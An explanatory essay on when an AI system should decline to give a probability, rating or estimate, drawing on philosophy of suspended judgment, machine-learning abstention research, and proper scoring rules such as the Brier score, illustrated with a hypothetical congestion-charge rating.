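# When an AI System Should Withhold a Numerical Judgment Rather Than Give One

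## What it means to withhold a number

People often ask AI systems for numbers, such as how likely a team is to win, how good an essay is out of ten, or how many passengers a new railway will carry. The systems usually give one. Sometimes it would be better not to, because the question rests on a mistake, several figures would be equally correct, the evidence does not favour one figure over others close to it, or the system is bad at that kind of question. Philosophers have studied these situations in work on suspended judgment and presupposition, and computer scientists have studied them in work on abstention. The two groups have had little contact. Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, describes the computer science research as largely unknown to philosophers.

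A *numerical judgment* is a number that a person or system gives in answer to a question. To *withhold* one is to respond to a request for a number without giving one, for whatever reason. A system that replies "about 12 percent, but I'm not sure" has given a number and expressed doubt about it, so it has not withheld a judgment.

### Probabilities, ratings and estimates

A numerical judgment can be a probability, an estimate of a quantity, or a rating. Someone could make all three about a congestion charge, a fee that drivers pay to enter the centre of a city. How likely the charge is to survive the next election is a probability, a number from 0 to 1 (or a percentage) given to an event that will either happen or not. The percentage by which the charge reduced traffic is a quantity. It has some value whether or not anyone measured it, and an estimate is better the closer it comes to that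 value. A score from 0 to 10 for how effective the charge was is a rating.

Ratings can lack a fixed meaning, which is rarely a problem for the other two kinds of number. The percentage of cars that stayed away is a fact about the city, but a "7" for effectiveness is undefined until somebody explains what the scale measures and how a 7 differs from a 6. If the person asking adds that each point stands for a two percent fall in traffic, the rating becomes an estimate in different units.

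A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is 70 percent likely has a credence of 0.7 in rain. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster announces a 70 percent chance of rain for each of many days, it rains on 70 percent of them. Calibration describes her forecasts over the long run, not how good any single forecast was.

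### Questions without answers, and people without opinions

Some questions have no true answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* takes its definition of a *presupposition* from the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel. A question's presupposition is a statement that must be true for the question to have any true answer. "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" presupposes that the meeting took place. Its direct answers are that there was a quorum and that there was not. If the meeting did not take place, neither is true on this account, and the right reply is to say so. Belnap and Steel call such a reply a *corrective answer* and do not count it as a direct answer. A question with at least one true direct answer is a *sound question*.

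*Suspended judgment* is neutrality on a question that one has considered. A juror who has heard the prosecution but not yet the defence should be in this state about the defendant's guilt. A passer-by who knows nothing about the trial also has no opinion, but has never considered the question and so has not suspended judgment. Philosophers disagree about what this state is. Jane Friedman, in *Suspended Judgment*, treats it as a settled attitude and allows that a person who has it may still lean to one side.

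*Abstention* is the machine learning term for a system's declining to give any of its ordinary answers. One of Schuster's examples is a program that names the breed of a dog in a photograph. Its ordinary answers might be husky, labrador, dachshund and retriever, and an abstaining version has one more output, equivalent to "I do not know". An instruction can produce much the same behaviour in a language model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) instructed a model to answer only if its probability of being correct was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to return "IDK". The model was given two example questions with their correct responses. One asked for the capital of France, and the response was "Paris". The other asked for the exact integer that an unspecified person privately chose yesterday, and the response was "IDK".

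In the second example, IDK is the right output because any guess would almost certainly be wrong, but no amount of evidence could improve the guess until somebody said which person the question was about. IDK would be equally right for an obscure date that the model had failed to learn, so a reader who sees only "IDK" cannot tell whether to look the answer up or ask a more specific question.

Researchers also define abstention differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether language models know when not to answer, counts any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that offers caveats or a partial answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusal to answer but treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty. Under either definition, a heavily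 hedged figure might count as abstention, but it would not count as withholding, which depends only on whether the reply contains a number.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with knowledge

A system can also withhold a number that it is able to give. If an employee asks an office assistant for a colleague's salary, the assistant should refuse even if it can read the exact figure in a file. That refusal is on grounds of policy, just as refusing to help with a dangerous project is on grounds of safety. Withholding on *epistemic* grounds, meaning grounds that concern knowledge, is different because the number itself would be defective. A rough test is to imagine that nobody could misuse the number and that no rule forbade giving it. The objection to revealing the salary would then disappear, but the objection to rating a congestion charge that never existed would remain.

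Wen and colleagues put both kinds of reason into one scheme. They consider whether anyone can answer the query, how confident the model is in its response, and human values such as safety and privacy. Each gets a score from 0 to 1, and a 0 on any of them means the system should abstain completely. This is sensible for an engineer deciding whether to let an answer through, but it serves the person asking less well, because "I can't answer that" doesn't tell them whether a good figure exists. Kirichenko and colleagues cover only questions that have no definite answer, and leave refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright to a related line of research.

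The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), ranks responses separately for uncertainty and for confidential information. When the model is uncertain, the order from best to worst is a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When confidential information is involved, the order is a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission and a leak. The uncertainty ranking has no separate place for a reply that corrects the question. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an update of August 18, 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

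Statistics Canada marks these differences with symbols in its tables, so readers can see why a number is missing. In its *Standard table symbols*, three dots mean "not applicable" because no number is logically possible, as with legal drivers under 15 years of age. An F means that the figure is too unreliable to publish, and an x means that the agency has suppressed it to protect someone's confidentiality. A true zero appears as an ordinary 0. Authors should not use the three dots for a figure that is merely unreliable, or the x for anything except confidentiality. In an archived table, *Quality indicators*, a figure gets an F when its coefficient of variation (the likely sampling error as a percentage of the estimate) exceeds 35 percent.

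### One request in four situations

Suppose someone asks an AI system to rate, from 0 to 10, how effective a city's 2024 congestion charge was. They might ask this in any of four hypothetical situations.

In case A the city council debated a charge but dropped it, so the city never introduced one. A rating of 0 would be a direct answer, though it may look safe, because it implies that a charge was in force and achieved nothing. Under Statistics Canada's rules, the table would show the three dots. The equivalent in conversation is a corrective answer.

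In case B the city did introduce the charge, but "effective" could mean less traffic, cleaner air or more revenue. If traffic fell sharply, the air hardly changed and revenue was about half what the council had hoped for, then an 8, a 1 and a 5 might each be correct on one reading of the word. No evidence is missing. This report calls such a task an *indeterminate rating*, meaning that more than one value is correct because the request allows several readings. Statistics Canada's list has no symbol for this, presumably because an agency decides what a column measures before filling it in.

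In case C the person asking has defined effectiveness as the percentage fall in traffic, with one point for every two percent. A correct rating now exists, but the city counted cars on only three days. Traffic on those days was 4, 12 and 18 percent lower than on the same days a year earlier, which would give ratings of 2, 6 and 9. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) describe a comparable case in medicine, where a doctor has contrasting test results and makes no diagnosis until further tests come in. The missing evidence can be a single fact. In an example from *AbstentionBench*, a dog has been prescribed 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight.

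In case D the counters ran all year and the data are good, so a competent traffic engineer could work out the rating in an afternoon. The problem lies in the system rather than the question. On earlier questions of this kind where the true figure later became known, the system's ratings were wrong by three points or more about half the time. One possible cause is unfamiliar material. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that makes no prediction for patients younger than those in its training data, and a model that learned about traffic from very large cities might do badly on a small one.

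### The order of the checks

Each case fails a different check, and a system should be able to pass all of them before it gives a number.

| Check | What it asks | Case that fails | What would make a number possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | Does the question have a true answer? | A | Only a different question |
| Scale | Does the scale have one correct value? | B | A statement of what the rating measures |
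| Evidence | Does the evidence support a single figure? | C | More days of traffic counts |
| Reliability | Is the system accurate enough on questions of this kind? | D | A better system, or a human expert |

The order of the checks matters because each one relies on something the previous ones supply. A record of reliability shows how far a system's answers fell from the correct ones, so it requires correct answers to exist. Case A has no correct rating. Even if a system had come within half a point on every real congestion charge in the world, that record would be no reason to trust its rating of a charge that no city introduced.

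More traffic data would not help in case A either. A full year of counts would show how traffic in the city changed during 2024, perhaps because fuel became more expensive or a tram line opened, but it would not show the effect of a charge. The extra data could even make a baseless rating look well founded. Defining the scale more carefully would not help, because even a precise definition, such as "the percentage fall in traffic that the charge caused", would describe something that never happened.

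The same holds for cases B and C in the table. In case B, perfect traffic counts would be enough to give a rating if "effective" refers to traffic, but they would not show whether traffic was what the person cared about. In case C, even a system with an excellent record would have only three days of counts to work from.

Much of the older research on abstention had little need for the presupposition and scale checks. In the classifiers that Schuster describes, somebody has fixed the question and the possible answers in advance. A tumour is malignant or benign, for example, and the system abstains because a particular tumour falls close to the line between the two or looks unlike anything in the training data. A chatbot lacks this protection because its users write the questions. Kirichenko and colleagues list false premises and unclear intentions, along with missing context and out-of-date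 knowledge, among the situations that call for abstention. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, objects to the common practice of computing one confidence score and abstaining whenever it is low. Wagner argues that this confuses a wrong answer to an answerable question (the danger in case D) with any answer to a question that the system should not have answered (the danger in case A).

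Each check depends on the ones before it, but a system can work through them in any order. It may discover that it is in case A while looking for traffic counts. It must not treat passing a later check as compensation for failing an earlier one. If a request fails several checks, the system should first report the failure that comes earliest in the order, because a person who hears only that the data are thin may collect more data about a charge that never existed.

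The system may check the presupposition and still be unable to tell whether the city ever had a congestion charge. It can then answer a different question with a number, by giving the probability that the city introduced a charge in 2024. A probability is appropriate here because the question has a true answer whether or not the city introduced one.

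## How withholding differs from answering 50 percent

A system that has no idea whether a claim is true could answer "50 percent", which looks neutral and gives the person asking a number. If suspended judgment were just a credence near the middle, that answer would express it fully, and a system would never need to withhold a probability merely because it had no opinion.

Being neutral about a claim does not always call for withholding a number. Before a fair coin toss, a sensible person suspends judgment about whether the coin will land heads, but can still correctly say that the probability is 50 percent. People can also be neutral about claims where 50 percent would badly misdescribe what they know, and about claims where their credence is far from 50 percent.

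### The threshold view

The simplest theory that connects suspension with credence is the *threshold view*. On this view, a person believes a claim if her credence in it is at least some high value, say 0.9, disbelieves it if her credence is at most 0.1, and suspends judgment if her credence lies in between.

In *A Higher-Order Credal Account of Suspension (and Other Doxastic Attitudes)*, Brössel and Eder reject the view that suspension is a middling credence, but they explain its appeal. Philosophers already have Bayesianism, a detailed theory of rational credences in which credences obey the laws of probability and change in a fixed way as evidence comes in. If suspension is a middling credence, it is rational whenever that credence is, and philosophers don't need a second theory. The view also explains why someone who has never considered a question has not suspended judgment about it,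 since she has no credence in any of its answers.

The threshold view has rivals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes several mutually incompatible accounts of how belief relates to credence. Some of the rules for agnostics may not depend on which account is right. *Rational requirements for suspended judgment* (2021) compares a Bayesian threshold view with a logic of belief and finds strong objections to both, but it also identifies requirements they share, which a person can accept without accepting either theory.

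Anyone who holds the threshold view has to decide how wide the middle band should be, and it must include more than 0.5 alone. Del Rio (2022), in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, imagines a lottery with 500,001 winning tickets and 500,000 losing ones. A ticket owner's credence that her ticket wins should be very slightly above 0.5, yet she should plainly suspend judgment about whether she has won.

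### Ten sealed boxes

Jane Friedman argued in 2013 that no band of probabilities short of the whole range between 0 and 1 is wide enough to represent suspended judgment. In del Rio's restatement, a person with no evidence about a claim may suspend judgment on it. If she has no evidence about any of several claims, she also has none about whether all of them are true (their conjunction) or whether at least one is (their disjunction), so she may suspend judgment on those too.

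Suppose that ten strangers each send a woman a sealed box. Each box contains either a coin or nothing, and she has no evidence about which. Her credence that there is a coin is 0.5 for each box, and she treats the boxes as independent, so opening one would not change her credence about another. Her credence that all ten contain a coin must then be 0.5 to the tenth power, which is 1/1024, or about 0.1 percent. Her credence that at least one contains a coin must be 1023/1024. If she disbelieves claims with a credence below 0.1 and believes those above 0.9, she disbelieves that all ten contain a coin and believes that at least one does, though she has no evidence about what is in any of them. On Friedman's argument, she may be as neutral about whether all ten contain a coin as about whether any one does.

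Moving the thresholds only changes how many boxes it takes. With a lower threshold of 0.1, four boxes are enough, because 1/16 is about 6 percent. Del Rio calculates that with a threshold of 0.0001, thirteen claims still fit inside the band but fourteen do not.

Ten heads in a row are unlikely with a fair coin because we know that each toss has a 0.5 chance of heads and that the tosses are independent. The woman with the boxes only assumed the equivalent about her boxes. Perhaps all ten strangers were taking part in the same promotion. If she instead treats every proportion of full boxes as equally likely, her credence that each box is full is still 0.5, but her credence that all ten are full rises from 0.1 percent to 1/11, about 9 percent. The two figures differ by a factor of 93, and her evidence favours neither, so it gives little support to the 0.1 percent. Switching to the second method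 would not save the threshold view, since with *n* boxes it gives 1/(*n* + 1), which also eventually falls below any threshold.

If a system says "50 percent" whenever it has no idea whether a claim is true, then to be consistent it should put the chance that ten obscure, unrelated claims are all true at about 0.1 percent. Most readers would take that as a confident denial.

### Stretching the band

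The middle band could include every credence except 0 and 1. Friedman argues against even this version, using the example of a table's exact length. There are uncountably many possible lengths, and a person's credences in them cannot add up to more than 1, so she must give most of them a credence of 0 even if she knows nothing about the table. Yet with no evidence, she may suspend judgment about whether it is exactly 2 metres long, even if her credence in that length must be 0.

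Del Rio (2022), in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*, replies that the argument fails to distinguish what her evidence allows from what her other credences require. The laws of probability require her to give some lengths a credence of 0, but they do not determine which ones. She could give 2 metres a credence above 0 and lower her credence in other lengths to compensate.

He also distinguishes two people who might both be said to have no evidence. Philo has a ticket and does not know what it is for. Sophie has a ticket in a lottery that she knows has uncountably many tickets and one winner. Philo can reasonably suspend judgment about whether his ticket wins. Sophie has to be as confident as anyone can be that hers loses, so it would be strange for her to be neutral about it too. Friedman's argument needs ignorance like Sophie's to get a credence of 0, but suspending judgment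 is plausibly permitted only for ignorance like Philo's.

The reply is convincing, but del Rio has his own reasons for rejecting the wide band. If every credence below 1 counts as suspension, belief requires complete certainty. Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket raffle would have a credence of 0.999999 that it will lose, but would still be suspending judgment. Under standard Bayesianism, a credence of 1 can also never fall, so nobody could rationally give up a belief. Some defenders answer that certainty depends on context. Daniel Greco says that he is normally certain of the time shown on his computer, but would stop being certain if someone asked him to bet his life on it for a penny. Del Rio responds that he himself would decline the bet and still believe that it was 5:26.

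Del Rio also rejects replacing the single credence with a range. He describes an urn containing an unknown number of marbles, each red or blue, and says that a person may suspend judgment about whether any are blue. Since there could be any number of marbles, her range for "some are blue" must extend up to 1. But her credence that a book will stay on her desk for the next second is slightly below 1, so part of the range lies above it, and she cannot count as more confident about the book than about the marbles. Del Rio concludes that credences alone cannot determine whether someone is suspending judgment.

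### Two ways to arrive at 50 percent

Brössel and Eder try to rescue the credal approach by adding a second level. In their account, a person has several strategies for reasoning from her evidence to a credence. She gives each a weight according to how accurate it has been, much as a layperson decides how far to trust several experts. Her overall credence in a hypothesis *H*, given her evidence *E*, is the weighted average

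Cr(*H*) = *w*₁ × *RS*₁(*H* | *E*) + *w*₂ × *RS*₂(*H* | *E*) + …

where *RS*₁ is the credence that the first strategy recommends and *w*₁ is its weight. The weights add up to 1.

An agent believes a proposition *H* only if every strategy with a positive weight recommends a high credence in it. If they all recommend a middling credence, she *strongly suspends* judgment. If some recommend a high credence and others a low one, she *weakly suspends* judgment, a state that Brössel and Eder also call ignorance.

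A fair coin is a case of strong suspension, since every reasonable strategy yields a credence of 0.5. An unproved mathematical conjecture, however, is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so 0.5 cannot be the right credence. Suppose a mathematician gives equal weight to two strategies, one yielding 0.98 and the other 0.02. Her overall credence is 0.5, the same as for the coin, but neither strategy yields that value.

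This explains why coins and sealed boxes seem so different. Someone about to toss a fair coin a hundred times disbelieves that every toss will land heads, because that outcome is very unlikely on all her strategies. With del Rio's urn, her strategies can differ on whether all the marbles are blue, so she can suspend judgment about that while still thinking it more likely that some are blue than that all are.

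One drawback of the account, which Brössel and Eder accept, is that a person can have the same credence in two claims and believe only one of them, because her strategies agree about that one and disagree about the other. The account also depends heavily on which strategies she keeps. A strategy that treats red and blue alike can never give "all blue" more than 0.5, because it must give "all red" the same credence and the two cannot both be true. If she used only strategies like this, none would give "all blue" a high credence, and she would not count as weakly suspending judgment about it. To count, she needs at least one strategy that favours blue, and it is not obvious why she should give that strategy any weight.

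Brössel and Eder present their account as an answer to del Rio, but they concede his main point, that whether a person suspends judgment doesn't depend only on her credence in the claim. So someone who suspends judgment can also answer "50 percent," but the answer doesn't show that she has suspended judgment. "50 percent" is a complete answer for the coin, but for the conjecture it leaves out the disagreement that produced the number.

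### What suspension might be instead

Friedman argues instead that suspended judgment is an attitude to a question. In *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (Friedman, 2024), she points out that "Sam believes that grass is green" is good English, but "Sam suspends judgment that grass is green" is not, because Sam suspends judgment about *whether* grass is green. Suspension also cannot be an attitude to all the possible answers, because a person who has never heard of sulphur can suspend judgment about what the earth's core is made of without understanding sulphur as a possible answer.

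Friedman adds that suspending judgment involves some interest in the answer. In *Why Suspend Judging?* (Friedman, 2017), she argues that a person is inquiring into a question if and only if they have suspended judgment about it. A person counts as inquiring if the question is on their agenda and they are sensitive to information that bears on it, even if they are not actively gathering evidence.

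Matthew McGrath objects that people can suspend judgment without inquiring. In an example that Friedman quotes from their published debate, someone has to judge whether an employee should lose their job, and better evidence will arrive next week. She worries that she will jump to a conclusion before then, so she makes herself stop being curious. McGrath thinks she is still suspending judgment. Friedman replies that if a genie removed all of this person's interest in the question, she would be back where she was before she ever considered it, with neither a belief nor any other attitude about it. If some interest remains, the example is no problem for Friedman's view.

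The reply is consistent, but it relies on a claim that Friedman admits intuition cannot settle. Someone who has studied a question, found the evidence balanced and lost interest does seem different from someone who has never thought about it. Friedman could say the difference lies in what the first person believes about the evidence, but then that belief explains much of what suspended judgment was supposed to explain.

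In *Being Neutral*, McGrath distinguishes suspending judgment, refraining from judgment and agnosticism. To suspend judgment, he says, is to put it off, usually until some condition holds, while to refrain is just to leave it unmade on purpose. He regards agnosticism as the truly neutral counterpart of belief and disbelief. One of his examples, borrowed from Mark Schroeder, is a patient with new spots on his skin. Similar spots have always turned out to be harmless, but his doctor has ordered a test that will settle the matter in a few days, so the patient has good reason to wait for the result. His credence that the spots are cancerous might be only 3 percent, and he could say so while still suspending judgment.

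Thomas Raleigh thinks suspended judgment is a belief about one's own evidence. In a definition that Schuster quotes, it requires the opinion that "one cannot yet tell whether or not p". Staffel (2024), in *Suspension in inquiry*, treats it as a transitional attitude, held while a person is still working on a question. She accepts two standards of justification for attitudes, while traditional accounts have one.

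These theories differ about what a person learns when a system withholds a number because it has suspended judgment. On Friedman's view, she learns that the question is still open and that new information would be welcome. On McGrath's view, she can expect an answer once some condition is met, and she can reasonably ask what it is. On Raleigh's view, the system has made a claim about its evidence, which may be false. If the system has already read a document that contains the answer, somebody could point out that "I can't tell yet" is wrong. On Staffel's view, the system is still working on the question, so she should not treat the missing number as its final verdict.

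A chatbot that says "I can't tell" and then drops the subject fits Raleigh's theory better than Friedman's. Raleigh's is also the most useful reading for most purposes, because it gives the person asking something to check. But insisting on one reading for every case would be a mistake. A system that is waiting for a file to load and a system that has considered all the available evidence may both decline to give a number, but they should word their responses differently.

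### Reasons for staying neutral

Schuster reports Alexandra Zinke's distinction between *positive* and *privative* justification for suspending judgment. A person has positive justification when something supports neutrality itself, for example when a cup is on the borderline between blue and green, or when a lottery is fair, so that only chance decides which ticket wins. She has privative justification when neutrality is all that remains because she lacks enough evidence to believe or disbelieve. Beliefs, by contrast, always need positive support.

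In *The Varieties of Agnosticism*, Ferrari and Incurvati (2021) start from the words a neutral person might use. Asked whether Maria is at home, she answers "can't say". This expresses what they call the minimal agnostic attitude, which means that she has considered the question and refrains from both believing and disbelieving that Maria is at home. They require her to understand the question but, unlike Friedman, not to be inquiring into it. A caveman asked whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson ought to reply "What?!", which is not an answer. Nor is a person agnostic about spiders' eyesight if she is so afraid of spiders that she changes the subject whenever they come up.

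People who say "can't say" can mean different things. In *epistemic suspension*, as Schuster summarises Ferrari and Incurvati's terms, a person thinks better evidence could settle the question in principle, though she does not expect to get it. In *indeterminacy suspension*, she thinks there is nothing to settle. The standard example is the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that some philosophers regard as neither true nor false.

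Two of the four congestion charge cases fit these descriptions fairly well. In case C, where the city counted cars on only three days, the attitude is epistemic suspension, because more counts would have settled the rating but nobody can make them for 2024 now. Case B is closer to indeterminacy. Until somebody says what "effective" means, nothing about the city makes 8 a better rating than 1. Case A fits neither description. Anyone who knows that the city never introduced a charge has no open question to be neutral about, and if she suspended judgment anyway, she would, on Friedman's view, be taking an interest in an answer that does not exist.

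### Do machines suspend judgment?

Schuster asks how closely abstaining classifiers match what philosophers describe, starting with why the classifiers abstain. In *outlier abstention*, the input is too unlike the training data. A program trained to identify dog breeds from summer photographs might receive a photograph of a cat, or of a husky in the snow. In *ambiguity abstention*, the input fits more than one answer, as when a dog has the build of a retriever and the coat of a labrador. Schuster matches ambiguity with privative justification, because the evidence conflicts, and outliers with positive justification, because being an outlier is itself a reason to abstain.

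This match is doubtful. If half of all tumours with certain measurements are malignant, a new tumour with those measurements is ambiguous, but it also resembles a ticket in a fair lottery, a standard example of positive justification. The husky in the snow is an outlier because the program has seen too little that resembles it, which seems to be a lack of evidence. In the cat's case, the problem is with the question, because none of the answers the program can give is correct.

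Schuster also distinguishes systems by how they are built. An *attached* system has a separate component, the rejector, that determines whether the system abstains. The rejector may examine the photograph before it reaches the classifier, or it may check whether the classifier's choice of breed is certain enough. In a *merged* system, the classifier itself learns to produce abstention as one of its outputs.

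There are two ways to train a merged system. With *labelled* abstention, people mark some of the training photographs, perhaps the blurred ones, as cases for abstention. With *unlabelled* abstention, people mark every photograph with a breed, and the system has to learn from penalties when to abstain. The penalty might be 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer and 0.2 for an abstention, whatever the true breed. The system then has to learn for which photographs a penalty of 0.2 is better than the risk of a wrong answer.

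Schuster concludes that unlabelled merged systems come closest to suspended judgment. An attached system abstains in response to the question "is this answer certain enough?" rather than "which breed is this?", and if its rejector runs second, it has already picked a breed. A labelled system learns abstention as another correct answer, which Schuster compares to indeterminacy suspension. An unlabelled system abstains to opt out of answering when the breed is unclear, which doesn't imply that nobody could identify it. This is like epistemic suspension.

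She adds that merged systems can provide more information about why they abstained. In an experiment she describes, Thulasidasan and colleagues scrambled the labels on 10 percent of their training images and added a smudge to each of those images. Although no image was labeled for abstention, the system learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map showed that the smudge was responsible. When the researchers instead scrambled the labels on all the monkey images, the heat map highlighted the monkeys' features. An attached system of the usual kind can show only that its certainty was too low, though a person may work out more from the evidence for each breed.

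Her ranking depends on how a system works internally, and much of the difference can be invisible to users. Chow's rule derives a threshold for abstaining from the penalties for errors and abstentions. Under this rule, a perfectly trained system with a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining abstains exactly when the probability of its most likely answer is below 0.8. An attached system with the same probabilities and a threshold of 0.8 would abstain on the same photographs. Real training only approximates this, but a user who sees "I abstain" learns much the same thing from either system.

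Chow's rule also leads back to the threshold view. For a question with two answers, the ideal unlabelled system abstains when, and only when, its credence is between 0.2 and 0.8. If it gave each of the ten sealed boxes a credence of 0.5 and treated them as independent, it would abstain on every box but firmly deny that all ten were full. Friedman's argument against reducing suspension to credence therefore applies to the system that Schuster considers closest to suspension.

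Schuster's case against attached systems is also weaker than it looks. A classifier that gives "husky" a probability of 51 percent has a highest-scoring answer, but that is hardly a settled judgment. A juror can lean towards a verdict and still be suspending judgment. On Raleigh's theory, a component that checks whether the evidence is good enough might even seem closer to suspension than a merged system. Schuster answers that a person must first be undecided and then reflect on it, and that a classifier and its rejector are arguably two systems, so neither is assessing its own evidence. But she acknowledges that on Raleigh's theory the belief about the evidence is part of being undecided, so it need not come second. That leaves only her point about two systems, which would no longer apply if a single network did both jobs.

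### Ratings, estimates and language models

Because Schuster's classifiers choose from a finite list of answers, her distinctions carry over most easily to ratings. A scale from 0 to 10 has eleven possible answers, and a system could learn to abstain as a twelfth. But her penalties treat every wrong answer alike, so uncertainty between 7 and 8 would count as much as uncertainty between 1 and 8, though only the second is a serious problem. Her training method also assumes that each example has one correct label. If people rated the same charge 8 and 1 because they understood "effective" differently, the system could learn to abstain on such cases, but it could not tell a disagreement about meaning from ordinary noise.

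Estimates of quantities need a larger change because there are infinitely many possible answers. The probability that traffic fell by exactly 12 percent is normally 0, so it makes sense to ask how likely an estimate is to be correct only after choosing a tolerance, such as two percentage points either way. Outlier abstention is easier to apply to quantities because it depends on how unusual the input is, not on the possible answers.

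Even if 50 percent is a good way to express ignorance about a yes-or-no question, ratings and estimates have no equivalent. A system that rates the congestion charge 5 out of 10 is claiming that the charge was moderately effective. If it gives an estimate halfway between the lowest and highest plausible figures, it is likewise making a claim about the traffic.

Language models also differ from classifiers in that they can write anything. A separate program that blocks uncertain replies is an attached system in Schuster's sense. A filter that stops certain topics from reaching the model is like the person who will not discuss spiders. Training a model on examples where the target reply is "I don't know" resembles labelled abstention, while penalising wrong answers more heavily than "I don't know" resembles the unlabelled kind. A model that receives its threshold in an instruction, as in the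 "IDK" example, belongs to neither group, because it has no separate rejector and may not have been trained to use that threshold.

The larger difference is that a language model can explain itself. It can say that the animal is a cat, whereas a classifier has to use a single output for the cat, the snowy husky and the dog that could be either of two breeds.

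## The case for always giving a calibrated number

A language model that can explain why a question is hard can also give a number, and there is a strong argument that it always should. Under the standard way of scoring forecasts, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Readers also need a number to compare with whatever threshold matters to them.

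### The Brier score

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way of marking weather forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to announce something they didn't believe. His method, the *Brier score*, takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, squares it, and averages the squares over all the forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70 percent loses 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. (Brier's original version also counted the forecast of no rain, which doubles every figure.)

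Suppose that a forecaster's credence in rain is *p* and she reports *q*. Her expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

Her report doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second term is zero only if she reports exactly what she believes. With a credence of 0.7, she can expect to lose 0.21 if she says 70 percent, 0.25 if she says 50 percent and 0.30 if she says 100 percent.

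Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if the honest report is the only one with the best expected score. Some rules that look reasonable lack this property. If the loss were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70 percent and only 0.30 by saying 100 percent, so she would do better to exaggerate.

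Brier noted that even a forecaster with no skill can do best by giving the usual frequency of rain in that place. His score is undefined when there is no forecast, so anyone who wants to use it to evaluate a system that sometimes abstains has to add a penalty for abstaining.

### Readers with different thresholds

Suppose a city's congestion charge may not survive the next election. A delivery firm could lease electric vans, which are exempt from the charge. The lease would earn the firm £100,000 if the charge survives and lose it £100,000 otherwise, so it is worth signing only if the chance of survival is above 50 percent. A shop in the same city could spend £5,000 on a parcel locker that would bring in £50,000 if the charge survives, which is worthwhile if the chance is above 10 percent. If an AI system puts the chance of survival at 40 percent, the shop should buy the locker and the firm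 should not lease the vans. If the system had said only that the charge would probably be abolished, that would have been enough for the firm but might have misled the shop.

Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy's view that ignoring uncertainty in forecasts "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value". Murphy was criticising forecasts that state only what will happen, but a reader who gets no forecast also lacks information about the uncertainty.

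Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove a general result about readers who treat every forecast as the true probability and do whatever is best for them on that basis. After many forecasts, such a reader can ask whether a different rule, such as "lease the vans whenever the forecast is 40 percent or more", would have earned her more. Her *regret* is the most she could have gained by switching rules. If the forecasts are calibrated, her average regret shrinks to zero in the long run, whatever her aims, provided there is some limit to how much she can gain or lose. Conversely, if average regret shrinks to zero for every such reader, the forecasts are calibrated. The forecaster does not need to know who the readers are or what they want.

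### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before she decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reports that Good was answering A. J. Ayer's question of why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had found similar arguments decades earlier.

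The delivery firm's decision illustrates the theorem. The firm thinks the charge has a 40 percent chance of surviving, so without a forecast it would not lease the vans and would neither gain nor lose money. Suppose it thinks the AI system is equally likely to forecast 70 percent or 10 percent, and would trust either figure. The firm would lease the vans if the forecast were 70 percent, expecting to gain £40,000, and would do nothing if it were 10 percent. Before hearing the forecast, the firm can therefore value it at £20,000. If the only possible forecasts were 45 and 35 percent, the firm would refuse the lease either way, so the forecast would be worth nothing but would do no harm.

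In the general proof, *f*(*j*, *k*) is the expected payoff of action *j* if evidence *k* turns up, multiplied by the probability of *k*. Good's result follows from the inequality

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

On the left, the agent chooses the best action after seeing the evidence, while on the right she chooses one action beforehand. The left side cannot be smaller, because after seeing the evidence she can still take the action she would have chosen without it.

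In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the proof's assumptions. Gathering the evidence must not change the facts in question. Lighting a match to check that it is dry, for example, leaves it useless. The agent must also be certain that she will revise her credences correctly and then choose the best action. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that the guarantee can fail in games, where an agent's actions may change how likely the different outcomes are. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that it also fails for agents whose credences are ranges instead of single numbers.

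### What calibration leaves out

Foster and Hart's result is weaker than it sounds because regret compares only rules that respond to the forecasts. In a city where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every day is calibrated and her readers will have no regret, even though she can't tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

To separate these abilities, Murphy divided the Brier score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

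Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

*Uncertainty* is *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the overall frequency of rain. Forecasters can't change it. The other two parts are calculated by grouping the days by forecast. *Resolution* measures how far each group's frequency of rain is from the overall frequency, and *calibration error* measures how far it is from the group's forecast. Both are averages of the squared differences, weighted by group size.

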